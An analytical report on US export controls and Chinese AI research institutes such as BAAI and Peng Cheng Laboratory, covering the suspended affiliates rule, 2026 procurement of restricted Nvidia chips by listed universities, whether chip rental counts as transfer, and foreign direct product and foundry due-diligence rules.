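The rule made suppliers responsible for tracing their customers' ownership. A supplier that knew a customer had a listed owner had to find out the size of the stake. If it could not, it had to apply for a licence where the owner's entry would require one, unless a licence exception was available. Liability was strict, so a supplier could break the rule without knowing that a listed party owned its customer. An affected company could ask the End-User Review Committee to exclude it from its owner's entry, but an exclusion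 counts as a modification and needs a unanimous vote.

The rule extends a listing only to companies that the listed organisation owns. If it had existed in 2021, it would have covered the companies that Beijing SenseTime owned, but not its parent company in the Cayman Islands or any sister companies.

BIS suspended the rule from 10 November 2025, after talks between Presidents Trump and Xi. In exchange, China suspended restrictions on critical minerals, according to Jones Day (2025). The White House presented the BIS suspension as part of the deal with China, but it applies to companies in every country (Thompson Hine, 2025). Under the suspension notice, the ownership test will return after 9 November 2026 unless BIS acts again (Federal Register, 2025).

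On 23 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two governments had extended the truce to 10 January 2027 (ChinaTechNews, *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10*, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension of the affiliates rule to the same day. China extended the suspension of its own measures by two months, according to Ma's report for the state-run Global Times, *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026). In early December 2026, the rule was due to return in about five weeks unless BIS extended the suspension again.

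The table shows which bodies an institute's listing covers with and without the rule. A "no" applies only if the goods are not for the listed institute itself.

| Relation to the listed institute | During the suspension | If the rule returns |
|---|---|---|
| Branch or department in China, not a separate legal person | Yes | Yes |
| Office abroad, not a separate legal person | No, unless BIS lists it | Yes |
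| Separate company, 50% or more in listed hands | No | Yes |
| Separate company, less than 50% in listed hands | No | No, but BIS advises extra checks |
| Parent organisation | No | No, but BIS advises extra checks |
| Sponsor without ownership, or partner university | No | No |

### Institutes without shareholders

BIS designed the ownership test for corporate groups, so it suits research institutes poorly. BAAI is a non-profit set up in 2018 with backing from Beijing's city government and with universities and technology companies as partners. Peng Cheng Laboratory was founded by the state. Neither has shareholders in the ordinary sense, though either can own shares in a company. The rule can therefore cover their commercial offshoots, but not the organisations that fund them, share staff with them or train models with them. Two laboratories founded by the same government are also not affiliates,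 because neither owns the other.

Suppose BAAI owns 60 per cent of a company that wants to import American server processors. While the affiliates rule is suspended, BAAI's stake does not create a licence requirement if the company is a separate legal person and will use the processors itself. The supplier should check the company's registration and address, and ask what the processors are for and who will run them. If they will go into BAAI's cluster, BAAI is the end user and the supplier needs a licence. If the affiliates rule were in force, the supplier would need a licence in either case, and the application would face the presumption of denial that applies to BAAI.

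A supplier with a delivery due after 10 January 2027 should therefore look up the shareholders now. When the rule first took effect, the usual grace period covered goods in transit until 29 October 2025, but not goods still in the warehouse. The rule's return would also affect the H200 licences of January 2026, because BIS put the ownership test into section 744.11. A supplier could no longer certify that a company 60 per cent owned by BAAI was not subject to that section.

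A laboratory that BAAI runs jointly with an unlisted university is harder to judge. The supplier first needs to know whether the laboratory is a legal person. A company owned equally by BAAI and the university would meet the 50 per cent test and come under the affiliates rule, but one in which BAAI held 49 per cent would not. A non-profit may have no shares to count, and BIS did not explain in the rule how to treat seats on a governing council or contributions of money and equipment.

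Many joint laboratories are only agreements between two institutions, so the customer is whichever institution places the order. If the university buys a server for the joint laboratory, the supplier should ask who will own it, where it will be kept and whose researchers will use it. If BAAI's staff will use it regularly, the supplier would have a strong reason to treat BAAI as an end user and apply for a licence. The affiliates rule would not change this, because the laboratory is not a company that BAAI could own.

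A professor might work three days a week at the university and two at BAAI. BIS can list individuals, but working for a listed institute does not by itself put someone on the list. If the professor orders a workstation with an RTX 4090 D for a university project, the university is the customer and usually needs no licence for the card. If the professor then takes the workstation to BAAI, that is an in-country transfer and needs a licence. The supplier should check which institution is paying, where the machine will go and what project it is for, and should ask for an explanation if an order comes from a BAAI email address but is to be delivered to the university. Ownership is irrelevant here too. The professor can also take ideas from one job to the other, and published research is not subject to the EAR.

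### The arguments over a wider rule

BIS argued for extending listings to affiliates because a listed organisation can set up a new company faster than the government can investigate and list it, and because adding such companies by name was taking a lot of effort. The agency expected the rule to produce only 245 more licence applications a year. It also asked the public whether the ownership threshold should be lower than 50 per cent, and it warned exporters about customers that had a listed party as a large minority shareholder or shared board members with one. A wider rule could require a licence for exports to these customers. Such a rule would be better suited to covering research institutes than one based on shareholdings, because the important question in a joint laboratory is who controls the machines.

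The burden is larger than the estimate of 245 applications suggests, because that figure leaves out time spent on checks and sales that cautious suppliers give up. Ownership records in some countries are incomplete or hard to obtain, and BIS acknowledged that its public screening list would no longer show every restricted party. Transport Topics' *US Pauses Crackdown on Blacklisted Chinese Firms* reported that companies would have had to overhaul their customer screening. China can also retaliate, and Washington suspended the rule in return for relief on minerals.

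For institutes, a wider rule would also be difficult to contain. If working with BAAI were enough to bring a university under its listing, the restrictions could spread to much of Chinese computer science, including groups whose work has nothing to do with defence. A control test would be narrower, but a supplier in California can't easily find out who decides how a laboratory in Beijing uses its servers. (Cloud companies face ownership tests of their own for customers of data centres outside China.)

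The 50 per cent rule is worth having for companies that institutes own, because it removes an easy way round a listing and suppliers can at least try to check whether it applies. For joint laboratories, listing the particular laboratory seems better. The committee can do that by majority vote, and suppliers then have a name to screen for. But the partners can close the laboratory and open another under a new name, which is the problem BIS complained about with companies.

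## Buying and renting restricted chips inside China

Resellers and small cloud companies in China offer Nvidia chips that US rules bar from export to the country, and their customers include universities on the Entity List. Most of the evidence comes from notices that Chinese public bodies publish when they invite bids and choose suppliers. These notices usually give prices and quantities but seldom a chip's origin. Most known contracts are for a few chips or a single server.

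### The contracts of 2026

Baptista (2026) reviewed 26 procurement and corporate records from that year for the Reuters article *Exclusive-PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*. The records showed that universities and research institutions had bought restricted Nvidia chips from Chinese suppliers or rented computing services that ran on them. The table lists the contracts Baptista described.

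| Buyer | Month (2026) | Chips | Terms | Price (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northwestern Polytechnical University, cybersecurity school | January | 8 H200s | Rental, 7 months | 441,700 |
| The same school | January | 8 H200s | Rental, 7 months | 441,000 |
| Northwestern Polytechnical University | Not given | 8 A100s and 8 A800s | Rental | Not given |
| Northwestern Polytechnical University, another institute | April | At least 24 A100s | Computing services | 375,000 |
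| Northwestern Polytechnical University, management school | October | 2 H200s | Purchase | 874,700 |
| Beihang University | April | 4 A800s | Purchase | 489,000 |
| A public institution in Shenzhen | January | 6 A100s | Purchase | 484,800 |
| Wuhan University of Technology | June | Server with 1 H100 | Purchase | 355,000 |
| Wuhan University of Technology | Not given | 4 A100s | Purchase | 344,000 |
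| Shenzhen University | September | 3 H100s | Purchase | 769,800 |
| University of Chinese Academy of Sciences | July and September | H800s and A800s | Computing services | 10 per H800-hour in one contract |

Northwestern Polytechnical University had the most contracts. Its management school chose Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology to supply two Nvidia H200s. Reuters could find no contact details for the company. EconoTimes' *Chinese University on U.S. Entity List Names Supplier for Two Nvidia H200* (2026) adds that the university's Entity List entry now carries a presumption of denial, a stricter review policy than it had in 2001.

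The cybersecurity school rented its H200s for fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model with a little more training, and for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. The April contract was for simulating structures and fluid flow, which is ordinary work for an aerospace university and does not have to involve AI.

Beihang is also listed. Baptista does not describe Shenzhen University or Wuhan University of Technology as listed, but they also obtained H100s through Chinese suppliers. So did Tsinghua University. WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, studied 54 procurement records for *Deep Learning* (2026) and found that Tsinghua awarded contracts for A100s, H100s and RTX 5090s between November 2025 and May 2026. Listed and unlisted universities thus seem to buy the same chips in the same market.

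Baptista does not name BAAI or Peng Cheng Laboratory as a buyer. The suppliers that serve listed universities would presumably serve them too, but that is an inference.

### Earlier counts

Chinese military buyers were ordering American chips well before the countrywide controls. In *Silicon Twist* (2022), Fedasiuk, Elmgren and Lu of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied Chinese military purchasing records from 2020. They identified 97 AI chips, nearly all designed by American companies.

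The orders continued after October 2022. In 2024 Reuters reviewed hundreds of tender documents and found that ten Chinese entities had acquired advanced Nvidia chips inside Super Micro, Dell and Gigabyte servers, according to investingLive. Later that year C4ADS (2024), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched more than 100,000 procurement documents for The New York Times. It identified 12 state-affiliated organisations that had bought restricted Nvidia chips since the controls began, and found that several organisations in the documents were on the Entity List.

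C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* gives a newer count, from contracts dated 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026. In that time Chinese universities and research institutions procured at least 56 restricted American-designed chips worth 11.94 million yuan ($1.7 million), or about 213,000 yuan each. Regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products often handled the deals. C4ADS (2026) considers the total almost certainly too low because it includes only chips named in the available documents.

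The four examples in the C4ADS study vary in how clearly they show purchases of restricted chips. The clearest is a contract awarded by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, for four A100s. Shanghai Maritime University had only issued a tender for two A800s and ten RTX 4090 gaming cards. Peking University's health science centre ordered Nvidia networking equipment, Dell storage and a Huawei server, and the Minzu University example is a facial recognition server with no chip named. C4ADS also argues that universities use their academic status to justify imports and obscure military ties, but it doesn't document this in any of the four examples. The count of 56 could still be right, since it comes from a larger set of contracts.

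Restrictions have made buying harder, at least for a while. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) analyses more than 3,800 military and government procurement records and traces a network of 374 companies. According to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026), the records contain more than 500 instances of military units seeking Nvidia chips by name or specification. The Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, which BIS listed in 2019 for developing military supercomputers, appeared to have more trouble getting chips after the controls of 2022 and 2023. Some of its tenders failed, and it had to reissue them in another form. Costello told the newspaper that the military needed about a year to adapt, partly by accepting lower specifications. Because the institute's difficulties followed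 the countrywide controls, three years or more after its own listing, they are weak evidence that the listing itself caused them.

### Resale under US law

If the two H200s were already in China when Shaanxi Bosuan agreed to sell them to Northwestern Polytechnical, the sale was an in-country transfer to a listed end user and needed a US licence.

The countrywide controls also apply to transfers within China, so a reseller needs a licence to supply H100s to Shenzhen University too. As with imports, listing matters more for weaker products such as the RTX 4090 D, which a dealer can usually sell to an unlisted university without a licence.

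Some Nvidia products are outside the EAR even when the customer is listed. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* explains that Chinese companies can lawfully sell products made outside the United States to a listed university if the products fall below certain technical thresholds and do not contain too many controlled inputs. Fewer products qualify if the university has a footnote 4 designation, as Northwestern Polytechnical does.

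Chips imported into China lawfully may still need a licence when they are resold to a listed institute. In March 2026 Baptista (2026) reported that Beihang had procured a Super Micro workstation with four A100s and that Harbin Institute of Technology, another listed university, had procured a Super Micro system with eight. CRN's *Supermicro Servers With Nvidia GPUs Sold To China Military-Linked Universities* notes that the servers might have been shipped to China legally, since the A100 went on sale in 2020, before the controls, which is a good reason not to call them smuggled. But if a dealer sold them to Beihang in 2026, that sale was a new transfer to a listed end user and needed its own licence.

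US authorities have few means of enforcing export controls against a small Chinese reseller. A company that does all its business in China may have no people or property within reach of American courts, and China has no extradition treaty with the United States. BIS can add the reseller to the Entity List, but that has little effect on a firm that buys its stock from other Chinese dealers.

Enforcement is easier against people and companies with American ties. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro, including a co-founder, with helping to smuggle at least $2.5 billion of US AI technology to China. The company was not a defendant and says it was a victim.

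The Wire China compared Nvidia's directory of official partners in China with procurement records and found at least 23 that had won bids since 2022 to supply universities, companies and laboratories on the Entity List. Amax Information Technologies in Suzhou, whose parent company trades in Taiwan and says it is headquartered in California, won contracts worth more than 7 million yuan from four listed universities. The largest, for 3.25 million yuan, was for servers containing chips that matched Nvidia specifications.

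Many of the contracts may not have included Nvidia products, let alone restricted ones, so these figures do not amount to 23 breaches of US law. Shandong Yiran, a partner that had won contracts from military buyers, told The Wire China that none of those contracts involved Nvidia products and that its agreements bar sales to customers on the US blacklist. If other partners follow the same policy, a listed university loses access to some established dealers that an unlisted one can use, though small resellers without such agreements have less reason to refuse to sell to it.

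### Whether renting is a transfer

The law is less clear when a listed university rents a server that stays in the cloud company's possession. BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016) defines an in-country transfer as a change of end use or end user and does not mention possession. Northwestern Polytechnical's cybersecurity school contracted for servers with eight H200s for seven months at a time. If the school had a whole machine to itself and decided what ran on it, one could argue that it became the end user for that period.

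The counterargument is that the school never receives the chips. The EAR elsewhere describes an end user as someone abroad who receives and ultimately uses an item, but a tenant sends data over a network and gets results back. The cloud company still owns and maintains the server, and can rent it to someone else when the contract ends. The argument is stronger when the customer buys metered time, as in the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences' H800 contract at 10 yuan per chip-hour. *China's Procurement of Restricted NVIDIA AI Chips* (Burgiss 2025) describes a similar arrangement at Huazhong University of Science and Technology, which bought 43 "unit months" of H800 use under a two-year service contract.

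BIS has generally dealt with remote access through special conditions, such as the promise about remote users in the H200 licences. BIS would have had less need for this condition if every rental were already an in-country transfer. But agencies sometimes repeat existing law in a licence, so the condition is only a hint about how BIS reads the definition.

The remote access rule of November 2026 is another hint. BIS (2026) presented it as a way to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. The rule does treat some changes in how a data centre uses its chips as in-country transfers, even if the chips stay where they are. But according to Morrison Foerster, this control applies only when a data centre, or a group of linked ones, provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies based in China and other countries under US arms embargo. One of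 the university's rented servers comes to

8 × 15,800 ≈ 126,000 TPP,

or about 1 per cent of the threshold. It would take about 95 such servers to reach it.

Ordinary metered rental is probably not an in-country transfer to the customer, but an exclusive lease of a whole server might be. Even without a transfer, a customer could break US law under General Prohibition Ten, which forbids people to buy, use or service an item subject to the EAR if they know it was exported unlawfully. Chinese universities and resellers are both hard for American courts to reach, so the legal question matters more to cloud companies with business abroad.

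### What an award proves

An award notice shows which supplier a buyer chose and usually the price, but not whether the chips arrived. Baptista notes that Chinese law requires public procurement agencies to verify that suppliers can fulfil an order before announcing the winner and signing the contract. This makes delivery more likely but does not guarantee it.

The same limit applies to the military records. They show that suppliers agreed to deliver Nvidia chips on the military's terms, but they do not cover final delivery, according to The New York Times. Costello nevertheless told the newspaper that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that US technology was equipping the Chinese military. Hundreds of orders over six years make it very likely that some chips arrived, but contracts alone are not irrefutable proof.

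Evidence that an institute uses a chip is stronger proof of access than evidence that it ordered one. NDTV's *Explained* (2025), a republished Reuters review of more than 100 tenders and academic papers, mentions a paper by researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory and three universities who used four H200s to train a model to detect AI-generated images. A professor at Beijing Jiaotong University advertised a laboratory with eight H200s. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's AI Chips Sought by Chinese Labs* (June 2026) found that some listed institutions say on their websites that they use older Nvidia chips. It identified at least seven universities with military or defence ties that were seeking H200s, including Beihang and Northwestern Polytechnical, but could not establish whether any had succeeded. It found no evidence of export control violations.

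The origin of the chips is harder to establish and depends on the model. A100s, A800s and H800s could be exported lawfully to unlisted Chinese buyers at some point before late 2023, so an award for one of them could involve legally imported chips. Northwestern Polytechnical rented H200s in January 2026. Until President Trump's announcement in December 2025, supplying an H200 to any Chinese entity broke US law, according to the Reuters report *Alibaba, ByteDance Eager for H200 Chips*. Licensed deliveries were still minimal in mid-July 2026. If the university's suppliers did provide H200s in mainland China in the first half of the year, somebody had almost certainly exported them illegally.

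The servers may not have been in mainland China, however. Baptista found little in the records about where they operated. A Chinese cloud company can sell time on machines in another country, where US rules on exporting them there are different. The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China* describes how engineers on the mainland can use chips in Hong Kong over network links, although the EAR treats Hong Kong as part of China.

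The two cards from October could have come from licensed stock, because ByteDance and Tencent had received H200s by August. But those licences excluded listed buyers. Whether the cards were smuggled or came from a licensed shipment, the university had no plausible lawful way to get them without a licence for the sale itself.

### Price and scale

Seven months is about 213 days, so a server with eight H200s provides

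8 × 213 × 24 ≈ 40,900 chip-hours.

The price of 441,700 yuan works out to about 11 yuan, or roughly $1.50, per chip-hour. The University of Chinese Academy of Sciences paid a similar price, 10 yuan per hour for an H800, which suggests that it paid an ordinary market rate, with no large premium for being on the Entity List.

Buying looks expensive compared with renting. The management school's H200s cost 437,350 yuan each, enough for more than four and a half years of continuous rental at 11 yuan an hour, even before adding the cost of a server and electricity. Cloud companies would take years to recover that price at this rate, so they probably paid less. The school may have paid a high retail mark-up because its order was very small.

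At an assumed MFU of 40 per cent, one rented server delivers over the seven months

8 × (990 × 10¹²) × 0.4 × (213 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 6 × 10²² operations.

This is ample for fine-tuning. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on a further billion tokens takes

6 × (30 × 10⁹) × 10⁹ = 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations,

which the server could finish in about 16 hours. The cybersecurity school could run hundreds of experiments of this size under one contract. It could even train a small model from scratch, with 7 billion parameters and about 1.4 trillion tokens.

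One of these contracts provides far too little compute to train a large model. The 70-billion-parameter example would take about 14 contracts. DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, activates 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its main training run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, equivalent to about 56 contracts.

All the chips that Northwestern Polytechnical is known to have rented in 2026, counting 24 for the April contract, have a combined peak 16-bit performance equal to that of about 29 H200s. Running together without interruption, they would have taken more than two years to complete the 70-billion-parameter example. Even if all 56 chips in the C4ADS count were H100s in one building, the same run would take about 14 months.

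An Nvidia spokesperson told Bloomberg that it would be "silly" to think the Chinese military would rely on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs". Michael Deng, an analyst at Bloomberg Economics, argued that a single eight-chip server is enough to adapt a leading Chinese open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) for autonomous weapons or cyber operations. The arithmetic supports Nvidia on training large models and Deng on the computing power needed for fine-tuning, though it does not show that any university has done such work. A listed laboratory can get a useful amount of computing from the domestic market to adapt existing models, but these contracts contain no evidence that it can get enough to train a leading model from scratch.

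### Whether larger purchases would appear

The known contracts may be small because listed institutes buy little, or because larger deals are not made public. Chinese public bodies generally have to publish their purchases, but private companies buying with their own money do not, and secret military projects have separate procedures. Some notices conceal the buyer's name, which The Wire China regards as a sign of a sensitive, state-controlled organisation. Others specify the required performance without naming a chip. C4ADS also found Nvidia chips listed within large orders for many different products, where a search is more likely to miss them.

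Some very large projects have nevertheless been public. The Reuters review republished by NDTV includes a tender from a county government's company in Jiangsu for 384 H200s and a plan in Urumqi for more than 8,000. A company in Hubei disclosed plans to install 128 H200 servers for the telecoms operator China Unicom. Tenders and plans are weaker evidence than awards, but they suggest that Chinese buyers don't always hide large orders of restricted chips.

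Private dealers have also handled far more chips than are listed in the university notices. The reported smuggling cases collected by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, include one dealer with 2,400 chips and another with 4,800. Most of these sales would not appear in procurement notices, and the chips could go to data centres whose customers include listed institutes.

Beijing's policy may have favoured small academic purchases. In January 2026 the Chinese government planned to allow H200 purchases only in special circumstances, probably limited to university research laboratories, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing reportedly limiting H200 purchases to those with special circumstances*. It later let some technology companies receive the chips. If officials made this exception for universities, it could have covered several that Washington excludes.

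A purchase of 1,000 H200s by a listed university would probably have left some trace. At the October price, the cards alone would cost about 437 million yuan, a huge sum for one university department. BAAI's purchases may be less visible, because it is a non-profit and procurement rules may not cover everything it buys. Renting would be even harder to notice. At 11 yuan per chip-hour, the computing for the 70-billion-parameter example would cost about 6.6 million yuan, less than $1 million. An institute could well afford that, but it would need to find a data centre with 1,000 well-connected chips to spare. Any procurement notice might mention only computing services.

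## Chip manufacture abroad and the foreign direct product rule

An institute that cannot buy the accelerators it wants could design its own and pay a foundry to make them. The most capable foundries are outside mainland China, and the largest, TSMC, does most of its manufacturing in Taiwan. A chip that TSMC makes there for a customer in Beijing can need a US licence, even though it never passes through the United States and may contain no American parts. This is because BIS uses its foreign direct product rules to claim jurisdiction over many foreign goods made with American technology, software or machinery. One of these rules covers powerful AI chips for any Chinese customer. Another covers almost any electronic product, but only if a party with a footnote 4 designation is involved. BAAI has that designation, but Peng Cheng Laboratory does not.

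### How a Taiwanese chip comes under US law

The foreign direct product rules are in section 734.9 of the EAR and share a structure, which BIS lays out in a table, *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024). An exporter checks how the item was made, then what it is, and finally where it is going or who is involved.

A chip can meet the production test in either of two ways. It may be the direct product of controlled US technology or software, for example if engineers designed it with programs from the American companies Cadence or Synopsys. Or it may come from a plant that is the product of US technology or has a "major component" that is. A major component is equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, so a few American etching or inspection machines are enough, and every leading foundry has them. BIS wrote in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence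 Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that it is extremely challenging to exceed its performance thresholds without US technology, software and tools.

The rules differ most in their product test. Some cover only items with particular classifications on the US control list, while others cover any item that meets the production test. The last test concerns the item's destination under some rules and the parties to the transaction under others.

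A chip that passes all three tests is subject to the EAR. According to BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* (2011), the exporter must then determine separately whether it needs a licence, based on its classification, destination, end use and end user.

### The advanced computing rule and the footnote 4 rule

The advanced computing rule, section 734.9(h), covers chips above the countrywide performance thresholds, computers that contain them and some of the technology for making them. It now applies to these items whatever their destination, and Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept this worldwide scope in November 2026. The licence requirement still depends on the destination. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains that a supplier needs a licence to send such a chip to China or to a Chinese company's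 subsidiary elsewhere. The requirement therefore applies whether or not an institute is listed, and ordering through Singapore does not avoid it.

The footnote 4 rule, section 734.9(e)(2), has no performance threshold. It can cover a memory module, a network card or a slow processor if the factory used certain kinds of US electronics, computing or telecoms technology. The rule applies to such an item if the supplier knows that a footnote 4 entity is a party to the transaction, or that the item will go into something such an entity makes, buys or orders. Under the EAR, knowledge includes being aware of a high probability, so a supplier cannot protect itself by not asking.

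In the Federal Register, the Bureau of Industry and Security cites sections 734.9(e)(2) and 744.11 in BAAI's entry but only section 744.11 in Peng Cheng's. The phrase "all items subject to the EAR" therefore covers many more foreign goods for BAAI than for Peng Cheng.

Every row of the table except the last covers foreign-made goods with little US content, shipped from outside the United States by a factory that uses American equipment.

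| Item | Unlisted institute | Peng Cheng Laboratory | BAAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre accelerator with a TPP of 4,800 or more | Licence | Licence | Licence |
| Advanced high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an accelerator | Licence | Licence | Licence |
| Accelerator below all the thresholds, made at 28 nanometres | No licence | No licence | Licence |
| Ordinary server memory | No licence | No licence | Licence |
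| Chip made without any US technology, software or equipment | No licence | No licence | No licence |

In the middle rows, Peng Cheng is in the same position as an unlisted institute. It can order Korean memory or a Taiwanese network card without a US licence if the US content is low enough, but it needs one for the same kind of product made in an American factory. However, BIS has another direct product rule for items destined for a supercomputer in China, whoever owns it, which may cover Peng Cheng's very large computers. The footnote 4 rule also applies to any equipment Peng Cheng buys for a joint project in which BAAI will be an end user.

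Foreign suppliers may limit this freedom in practice by refusing any customer on the Entity List without checking for a footnote, and an early case suggests that some do.

### Phytium, Biren and Moore Threads

TSMC made processors in Taiwan for Phytium, a Tianjin chip designer with close ties to NUDT. BIS listed Phytium in April 2021, together with four of the supercomputing centres. Footnote 4 did not exist yet, and an ordinary listing did not cover a Taiwanese chip with little US content. TSMC nevertheless stopped taking new orders from Phytium, according to press reports that month. TSMC depends on American equipment and customers, so it had good reason to drop a listed client even if the law might have let it continue.

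The Bureau of Industry and Security closed the gap in October 2022, when it applied footnote 4 to 28 listed organisations, including Phytium.

Biren, a Shanghai start-up, shows how a designer could try to work around the countrywide rule. In August 2022 it presented the BR100, an accelerator that TSMC made at 7 nanometres. The chip's advertised speed was 1,024 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so

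TPP = 1,024 × 16 ≈ 16,400.

When Biren announced the BR100, the chip's processing performance was more than three times the threshold that BIS introduced two months later. But the first version of the rule did not cover chips with links slower than 600 gigabytes a second, and Biren reportedly cut the BR100's published link speed from 640 to 576.

When BIS dropped the condition on chip-to-chip link speed in October 2023, it also added 13 companies to the Entity List with footnote 4: Biren, Moore Threads (a Beijing designer of graphics chips) and their subsidiaries. The listing was mostly redundant for Biren's BR100, which the new thresholds already covered. The footnote mattered more for Moore Threads, because its gaming cards were far below the thresholds and a foreign foundry could have kept making them if the company had not been listed.

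### Sophgo and the dies in Huawei's Ascend 910B

Huawei lost access to TSMC in September 2020 under an earlier direct product rule. Its Entity List entries carry footnote 1, and the Bureau of Industry and Security describes that rule as covering any item, provided the supplier has the required knowledge of Huawei's involvement. To get TSMC chips after that, Huawei would have needed a customer that TSMC did not link to Huawei.

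In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, found a TSMC-made die (the bare piece of silicon before packaging) in Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator. TSMC reportedly matched the die to an order from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to the bitcoin-mining equipment maker Bitmain, and stopped supplying Sophgo. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed Sophgo and related companies on 16 January 2025, 14 of them in China and two in Singapore, and gave all 16 a footnote 4 designation. It said they had helped develop advanced chips for weapons and surveillance, supplied Chinese public security agencies, and posed a risk of diversion to Huawei. It did not mention TSMC or the dies, or accuse Sophgo of having supplied that particular chip. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China went further in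 a letter to BIS, writing that exports of unpackaged dies to designers without BIS approval had let Huawei obtain millions of them.

The law already prohibited such an order without a licence. Anyone supplying TSMC's chips to Huawei needed one, as did anyone supplying a 7-nanometre accelerator above the thresholds to any Chinese buyer. But TSMC had difficulty finding out what it was making and for whom.

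### The foundry due diligence rule

BIS published a new rule for foundries on the same day it listed Sophgo. Until then, it had relied largely on warning signs. For example, it told foundries to look more closely at any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. By January 2025, BIS had concluded that chips with fewer transistors, which that warning sign did not cover, could also exceed its performance thresholds.

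Packaging was another weakness. A customer could order dies with 25 billion transistors each and have another company put two of them in one package:

2 × 25 billion = 50 billion transistors.

A foundry that shipped bare dies would never see the finished product. BIS found that even when a foundry packaged the chips itself, its contract might forbid it to analyse the customer's design file, and that such a file does not readily show how fast the chip will run.

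BIS therefore based the new rule on the manufacturing process and the number of transistors, both of which manufacturers can check. Process names such as "7 nanometres" stand for generations of manufacturing technology, and smaller numbers mean newer and denser chips. BIS defines an advanced logic chip as one made at "16/14 nanometers or less", or with non-planar (not flat) transistors (Holland & Knight, 2024). A foundry or packaging company that handles such a chip must now presume that the chip is a restricted data-centre accelerator. The company therefore needs a licence unless it can overcome the presumption in one of three ways.

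One option for a foundry is to work for a trusted designer. BIS publishes a list of "approved" designers that it considers a low diversion risk. Designers can also hold a temporary "authorized" status, which is easier to get. According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025), an authorized designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or a close US ally, and neither the company nor its ultimate parent may be based in Macau or a country under US arms embargo. According to Wilson Sonsini, it must also give the foundry information about its end users, which the foundry passes on to BIS. BIS (2026) extended the period for this status to 31 December 2026. After that, a designer can have it for only 180 days while BIS considers its application for approval.

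If the designer has neither status, the foundry can package the chip itself, outside mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau and other embargoed destinations, and attest that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* lists higher limits of 35 billion for shipments in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The remaining option is for a packaging company on another BIS list to package the chip and verify the transistor count.

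Nvidia's A100 has about 54 billion transistors, nearly twice the basic limit of 30 billion, but most phone processors are under that limit. So the two packaging routes let foundries keep making phone and car chips for designers that BIS did not know, including Chinese ones.

For a time it was unclear whether the rule still applied in full. BIS had based it on the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration, and in May 2025 the agency announced that it would not enforce that scheme. The committee chairman complained in his letter that foundries no longer knew whether they could ship bare dies to unapproved designers outside China without the checks, and he asked BIS to confirm that the checks were still required.

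### What changed in November 2026

BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 but kept the presumption about advanced chips and made it harder to overcome. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which is mostly about data centres, BIS said it wanted oversight of companies that use advanced chip factories in third countries.

The two packaging routes are now closed to designers in China and other countries of concern, and to designers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. They are also closed to designers whose ultimate parent is headquartered in any of these places. According to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), the aim is to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in Southeast Asia that keep their designs under the transistor limit and have AI chips made in South Korea or Taiwan. The main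 users of these routes had been small design companies without approved status, according to the same article. Six of the 24 packaging companies on the approved list are South Korean and could lose business.

The only remaining route is for approved and authorised designers. A Chinese designer cannot become authorised. It could apply for approval, but BIS would have to consider the designer a low diversion risk.

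As a result, being listed now makes almost no difference to what a foreign foundry can make for a Chinese institute at 16 nanometres and below. Until November 2026, TSMC could have made and packaged a small 7-nanometre chip with 10 billion transistors, designed by an unlisted institute in Beijing, without a US licence. It could have done the same for Peng Cheng, because the advanced computing rule did not cover a chip that overcame the presumption and was below the thresholds. It would have needed a licence for BAAI because of footnote 4. Now TSMC needs a licence for all three unless BIS has approved the designer.

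### One institute, two designs

Suppose now that BAAI takes a larger design to TSMC. The chip is a 7-nanometre accelerator that performs 400 trillion 16-bit operations a second, somewhat faster than an A100. TSMC's factory has American equipment, so the chip meets the production test. Its computing power is

TPP = 400 × 16 = 6,400,

which exceeds 4,800, so it is also within the product scope of the advanced computing rule. BAAI's headquarters are in China, and TSMC therefore needs a licence to deliver the chips. The footnote 4 rule leads to the same result, as does the foundry presumption. The case-by-case review that BIS introduced for the H200 is no help, since it covers only exports from the United States.

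Design files for a restricted chip count as controlled technology, and BIS says a Chinese designer generally needs a licence to send them to the factory that would make the chip. An engineer who emails the files from Beijing to TSMC in Taiwan could therefore break US law even if TSMC turns down the order.

An unlisted institute with the same 7-nanometre design would face the same obstacles, except those created by footnote 4 and an Entity List entry. Peng Cheng would also face them.

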